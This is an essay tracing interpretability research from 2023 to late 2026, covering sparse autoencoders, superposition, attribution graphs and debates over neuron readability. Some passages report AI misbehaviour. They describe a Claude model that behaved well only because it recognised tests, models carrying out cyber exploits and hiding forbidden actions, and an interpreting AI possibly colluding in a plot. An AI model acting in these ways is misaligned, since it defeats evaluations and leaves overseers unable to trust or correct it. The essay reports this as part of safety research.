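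One of his reasons was that the new features seemed as clean as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The Arabic feature passed many of the same kinds of test. But Olah had written the curve detectors' weights by hand, and nobody had explained in as much detail how the language model computes whether a text is Arabic. The one-layer model was also a favorable setting. Its neurons affect the output almost linearly, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this makes features more likely to be directions and the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

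Olah was also impressed that most features made sense, not just a chosen few. Jermyn's ratings support this for the dictionary of 4,096 features, but it was less true of larger dictionaries. In a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Templeton, Batson and Henighan wrote that most features in very wide autoencoders fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning, which they called a barrier to scaling up. This mattered a lot for Olah's forecast because large models presumably need very wide dictionaries.

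He also pointed to small systems of linked features. To write a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, the model uses one feature that fires on capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another that fires on the underscore and makes capitals more likely. These systems are easy to follow, but they aren't circuits in the earlier sense, because the features are linked only through the text the model produces and the model never learned to make them work together. The safety plan depends on the weights between features in successive layers becoming readable, and the experiment couldn't show whether they do because the model had only one layer of neurons.

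Universality was another reason. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second copy of the model, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the two models had the same design and training data, which makes this about the easiest possible test of universality. Some features, including those for base64 and capital letters, also resemble neurons the team had found in its softmax linear unit models, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

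### The evidence from another team

Olah's remaining reason, and the one that bears most directly on larger models, was that another group had reached similar results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two public models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-410M with 24. They mostly decoded the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, instead of the neurons.

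Using a similar automated test, they found that their features were easier to explain than single dimensions, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods. They also changed how the model completed sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" by editing features that represent the names. This required fewer edits than principal component analysis, one of the standard methods. They traced a feature that predicts closing parentheses back through features in earlier layers, which is closer to a real circuit than anything a one-layer model can contain.

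Their results got weaker further into the model. By layer 4 the method no longer beat the best alternative, and in the final layer it hardly improved on the alternatives at all. Cunningham and colleagues thought the automated test might be partly responsible, since it works poorly on features best explained by their effect on the output. Replacing one early layer's activations with the reconstruction raised Pythia-70M's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens its prediction is spread across, from 25 to 40. On neuron layers the method had "mixed success", because many of the learned directions never fired.

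The two studies were not fully independent. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, one of Cunningham's co-authors wrote that both teams had followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, though he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues also credited that report with focusing on sparse autoencoders while their own team was still exploring several approaches. The agreement between the studies is still useful because the teams used different code, models and parts of the network. He estimated that Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 parameters outside its vocabulary tables, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the Pythia models. Even the larger Pythia model was far smaller than the commercial models of 2023.

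Together, the studies gave good evidence that sparse autoencoders can pull meaningful features out of superposition, which Olah's team had doubted in May. The method's success on large models was still a prediction.

### What Olah left open

In the same thread, Olah asked whether the method would scale to large models, and whether researchers could turn a microscopic understanding of such models into "a macroscopic story that answers questions we care about". He did not say that he had solved superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which he helped draft, describes the need to scale up the analysis as "at least one other fundamental barrier" that would remain even if autoencoders fully solve superposition. In February he had been worried about superposition and more optimistic about scale, but by October scale was the main remaining worry.

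The engineering alone was daunting. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large has a million directions. The encoder and decoder each need 10,000 weights per direction, or about 20 billion parameters in all. Because many features are rare, the autoencoder might also need a large part of the model's training data. Bricken and colleagues thought it could cost more to train than the model itself, but they took some comfort in knowing that AI companies are good at this kind of problem. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Olah described Anthropic's interpretability work as a "high-risk, high-reward bet" that might not succeed in time to matter.

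### Reception in late 2023

The first reactions were enthusiastic. In *8th October 2023*, an entry on his software blog, Simon Willison (2023) wrote that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough". The best-known popular explanation was Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, from November. His main example was a feature for the word "God", which makes "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely to come next. The neuron that contributes most to this feature seems to respond mainly to non-English text.

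Alexander doubted that the method would be affordable, since interpreting a model like GPT-4 might take an autoencoder of about the same size, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The team's point about engineering expertise only partly answers this, because a company can know how to do something and still decide not to pay for it. He also asked what anyone would do with millions of features. Help from another AI might make it manageable to check whether a model uses racial stereotypes, but checking whether it is plotting to kill everyone is harder because the interpreting AI might be part of the plot, a concern Olah's team had raised in May. Alexander suggested using an interpreter too limited to scheme.

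Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to hold. But about 60% of his autoencoder's features fired extremely rarely, and nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which he couldn't interpret. When he tried blocking that direction, a similar group formed around another one.

On the Alignment Forum, one commenter questioned whether the features describe the input at all. In a one-layer model, a direction in the neuron layer is nearly equivalent to a change in the model's predictions. A feature for "the" in materials science is odd as a category of text, but makes sense as a way to raise the probability of words like "magnetic" and "scattering". The commenter noted that this interpretation must stop holding at some point in a deep network, where many layers affect the output through other layers. Cunningham's results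 suggest that the method doesn't depend on this interpretation.

Someone else in the discussion welcomed the progress but thought it did little to clarify what it means to understand a network. They called the approach a "weak method", one that people trust because it has worked so far, not because anyone can prove it will work on the next system. Another commenter replied that most practical alignment techniques had scaled well, but agreed that nobody yet knew how to scale this one. A reader asked which frontier models the team had in mind and when it would test them. The answer was Claude Instant and Claude 2, with no date given.

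## How the claim of an "engineering problem" fared, 2024 to December 2026

Anthropic's team had a first answer to the question of scale within eight months. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the method could extract recognizable features from a large commercial model, as Olah had predicted. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

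### Coffee shops and dark matter

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. He now saw five further hurdles to understanding networks mechanistically. He was fairly hopeful about them because few people had worked on them yet and researchers could tackle them in parallel, whereas superposition had often held up all the work that came after it.

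Olah was less hopeful about ever finding all the features. The team had found 13 million with the autoencoder, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. He guessed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, so the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. Claude could also answer questions about Olah himself, and the team was a long way from finding a feature for him.

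Olah compared these missing features to dark matter. They might be the vast majority of all features, and without a breakthrough it might be "effectively impossible" to find any rarer than some limit. For a layer with 10,000 dimensions, an autoencoder with a hundred times 13 million directions, or 1.3 billion, would need about 26 trillion weights, plus enough text for each rare feature to appear many times.

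The argument assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model might instead represent a shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, and then the list of features could be much shorter. But if Olah was right, his "engineering problem" had been solved only for the more common features, not for the ones that almost never activate, which had worried him most in February 2023.

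Even the features the team had found covered their subjects only partly. In the same update, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson distinguished a feature's specificity (how often the concept is present when the feature fires) from its sensitivity (how often the feature fires when the concept is present). Earlier work had mostly measured specificity, which is easier. To measure sensitivity, they had Claude rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to each of four concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features didn't match their labels perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together covered a broad topic. This matters for safety monitoring because a feature that fires only on deception but misses much of it would look perfect to someone who checked only the cases where it fired.

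Olah also corrected the definition of a feature. Engels and colleagues had drawn attention to features with more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, might form a continuous loop, with midnight on Tuesday represented between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah conceded that *Toy Models* had treated two claims as one: that each feature is a single direction, and that features add together and grow stronger linearly. He thought most interpretability work could survive without the first claim, but losing the second would mean going "back to the drawing board". A continuous feature also makes it less clear what a complete list of features would be, because it contains infinitely many directions.

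### What the dictionaries lose

Critics also questioned how much of a model's behaviour the autoencoders captured. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model performs when its residual stream at one layer is replaced with the best available reconstruction. The model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make predictions even worse.

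The usual scores made this hard to see. Researchers mostly reported the share of the loss they recovered, on a linear scale, but each further improvement in loss takes much more training than the last. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq suggested that a dictionary might capture only a tenth of the features and still raise the loss only slightly. Leo Gao, who also worked on sparse autoencoders, basically agreed and called the usual comparison with a deleted layer "really quite wonky". Neel Nanda agreed too, although he thought losses were hard to convert reliably into computing power and still expected the method to be useful.

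By then Nanda was running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team reported how well they worked on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. It compared a classifier built from a few readable features with a linear probe trained on labelled examples, and expected the classifier to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A classifier using about twenty features could fit the training examples, but it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the probe was almost perfect.

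In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their prediction "by and large seems to have been false". Attempts to use autoencoders for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model) had gone similarly badly. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had expected, which a probe can't do because someone has to label examples of what it should look for. This advantage matters to Olah's programme, which aims to find dangers that nobody thought to test for. But it's hard to trust an autoencoder to reveal unknown dangers if it handles a known one worse than a probe that takes little compute.

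### Circuits, one prompt at a time

Anthropic's team next studied circuits, which it couldn't test in the one-layer model of 2023. In March 2025 it published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later commercial model. An attribution graph shows which features activated which others as the model answered a particular prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much closer to the circuits of *Zoom In* than anything in the 2023 experiment, though the team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

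The attribution graphs cover single prompts because superposition causes problems in the weights as well as the activations. The weight between two features depends on how much the direction that one feature writes to overlaps with the direction that the other reads from. When there are more features than dimensions, unrelated directions overlap slightly, so many pairs of features have small weights that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called these interference weights and said that avoiding them had been their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

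Two layers with a million features each have a trillion possible weights between them, and a reader can't easily tell which ones matter. If a prompt activates only a hundred features in each layer, just 10,000 of those weights can affect the answer. Olah and colleagues had come to see interference weights as a central issue in moving from single prompts to a general account of a model. The 2022 safety plan requires such an account because it depends on showing that certain circuits never use features for deception. An attribution graph can show this only for a single prompt.

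### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By July 2025, when he recorded an interview with Wiblin, Nanda had given up his earlier hope of completely reverse-engineering models. The introduction to the interview summarizes his new aim as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other safety methods to fill the gaps. This would not be enough for enumerative safety, which requires a complete list of the model's concepts.

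Nanda's team announced that December that it would now work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It would measure its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests chosen to track a real goal. The team said it had learned little from its first six months of work on autoencoders after *Towards Monosemanticity*. It had improved the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it didn't know how small the error had to be before a dictionary was good enough. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", but it didn't rule out success with more time and investment, or say that others should stop trying.

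The main example of the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognizing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones. The researchers needed only one useful direction, and they could find it without identifying all the others.

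Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around their expected impact, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the approach's long dominance.

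### Were the neurons clean all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had introduced the idea of superposition, argued that they had been wrong about it. He had co-written *Zoom In* and now worked at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. He wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread their examples from InceptionV1. According to Cammarata, the neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars detects a V shape, and the circuit that seemed to spread a car signal over dog neurons groups objects by pose.

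The car circuit had been the main evidence that the network's mixing of features served a purpose. Olah and Cammarata had assumed that a later layer would recover the car feature from the dog neurons, but Cammarata now reported that nothing reads that combination. He had also never seen another such circuit and knew of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. He concluded that faults in the old design had made its later layers messy and that weak tools had made them look even worse.

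He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks had broader meanings, such as a single car neuron where a larger network had neurons for several kinds of car. If a shortage of space causes superposition, the smallest networks should instead have had the most superposition. This is his best evidence because it tests a prediction of the toy model in a real network. It is weaker evidence about language models, where Olah had expected more superposition.

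Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these meanings were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Another 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14. Part of the difference may come from how people count, since Cammarata acknowledged that his figure depends on where one sets the threshold for weak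 activations and what counts as one thing. Weak activations had also made the Anthropic team less confident in its own 2022 results.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since even a small rise in loss can undo a lot of training in a strong model. But if the model barely uses the weak activations, explaining them matters less.

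AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues concluded that most neurons have one computational role, or one that matters far more than the others, but accepted that some are polysemantic.

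Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes independent checks more important, and the first appeared within weeks.

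### Checks on the neuron results

A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the companion paper's sparsity test to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. These are the results for the four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token:

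| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So even if every neuron had a clear meaning, someone explaining a single token in the largest Gemma model would have to consider up to 286,000 neurons. The group also found that Goodfire's test had left out the shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token. Including it, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The group had not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

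Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, found more support for using neurons as units of interpretation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron would look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

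Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They reported that steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had in DeepMind's test.

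A model with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream in its own fixed direction, scaled by its activation. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, but its residual stream has only thousands of dimensions, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. Unless most neurons duplicate one another, the stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions, which is superposition. If Cammarata is right, researchers may be able to avoid much of the problem by reading the neurons instead of the stream. They would still have to work out which overlaps between neurons in different layers matter.

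A different concern came from testingthewaters (2026), who praised the Goodfire work in a forum reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but recalled that people had wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover a neuron's role in an unusual situation. testingthewaters also noted that nobody outside the leading AI companies can tell whether the results apply to their unpublished designs.

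### Anthropic changes its priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable parts, but over the previous year had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

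One reason was that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers who rely on what a model writes may therefore miss problems they would find in its activations.

Models had also begun to cause real incidents. Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation had driven its decision. Lindsey considered these natural questions for interpretability, and his team had put significant effort into answering them.

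These reasons concern the urgency of safety work, not superposition itself. The team had not abandoned sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described as "a valuable tool" in June. But it was also developing methods that don't need a list of features, such as natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.
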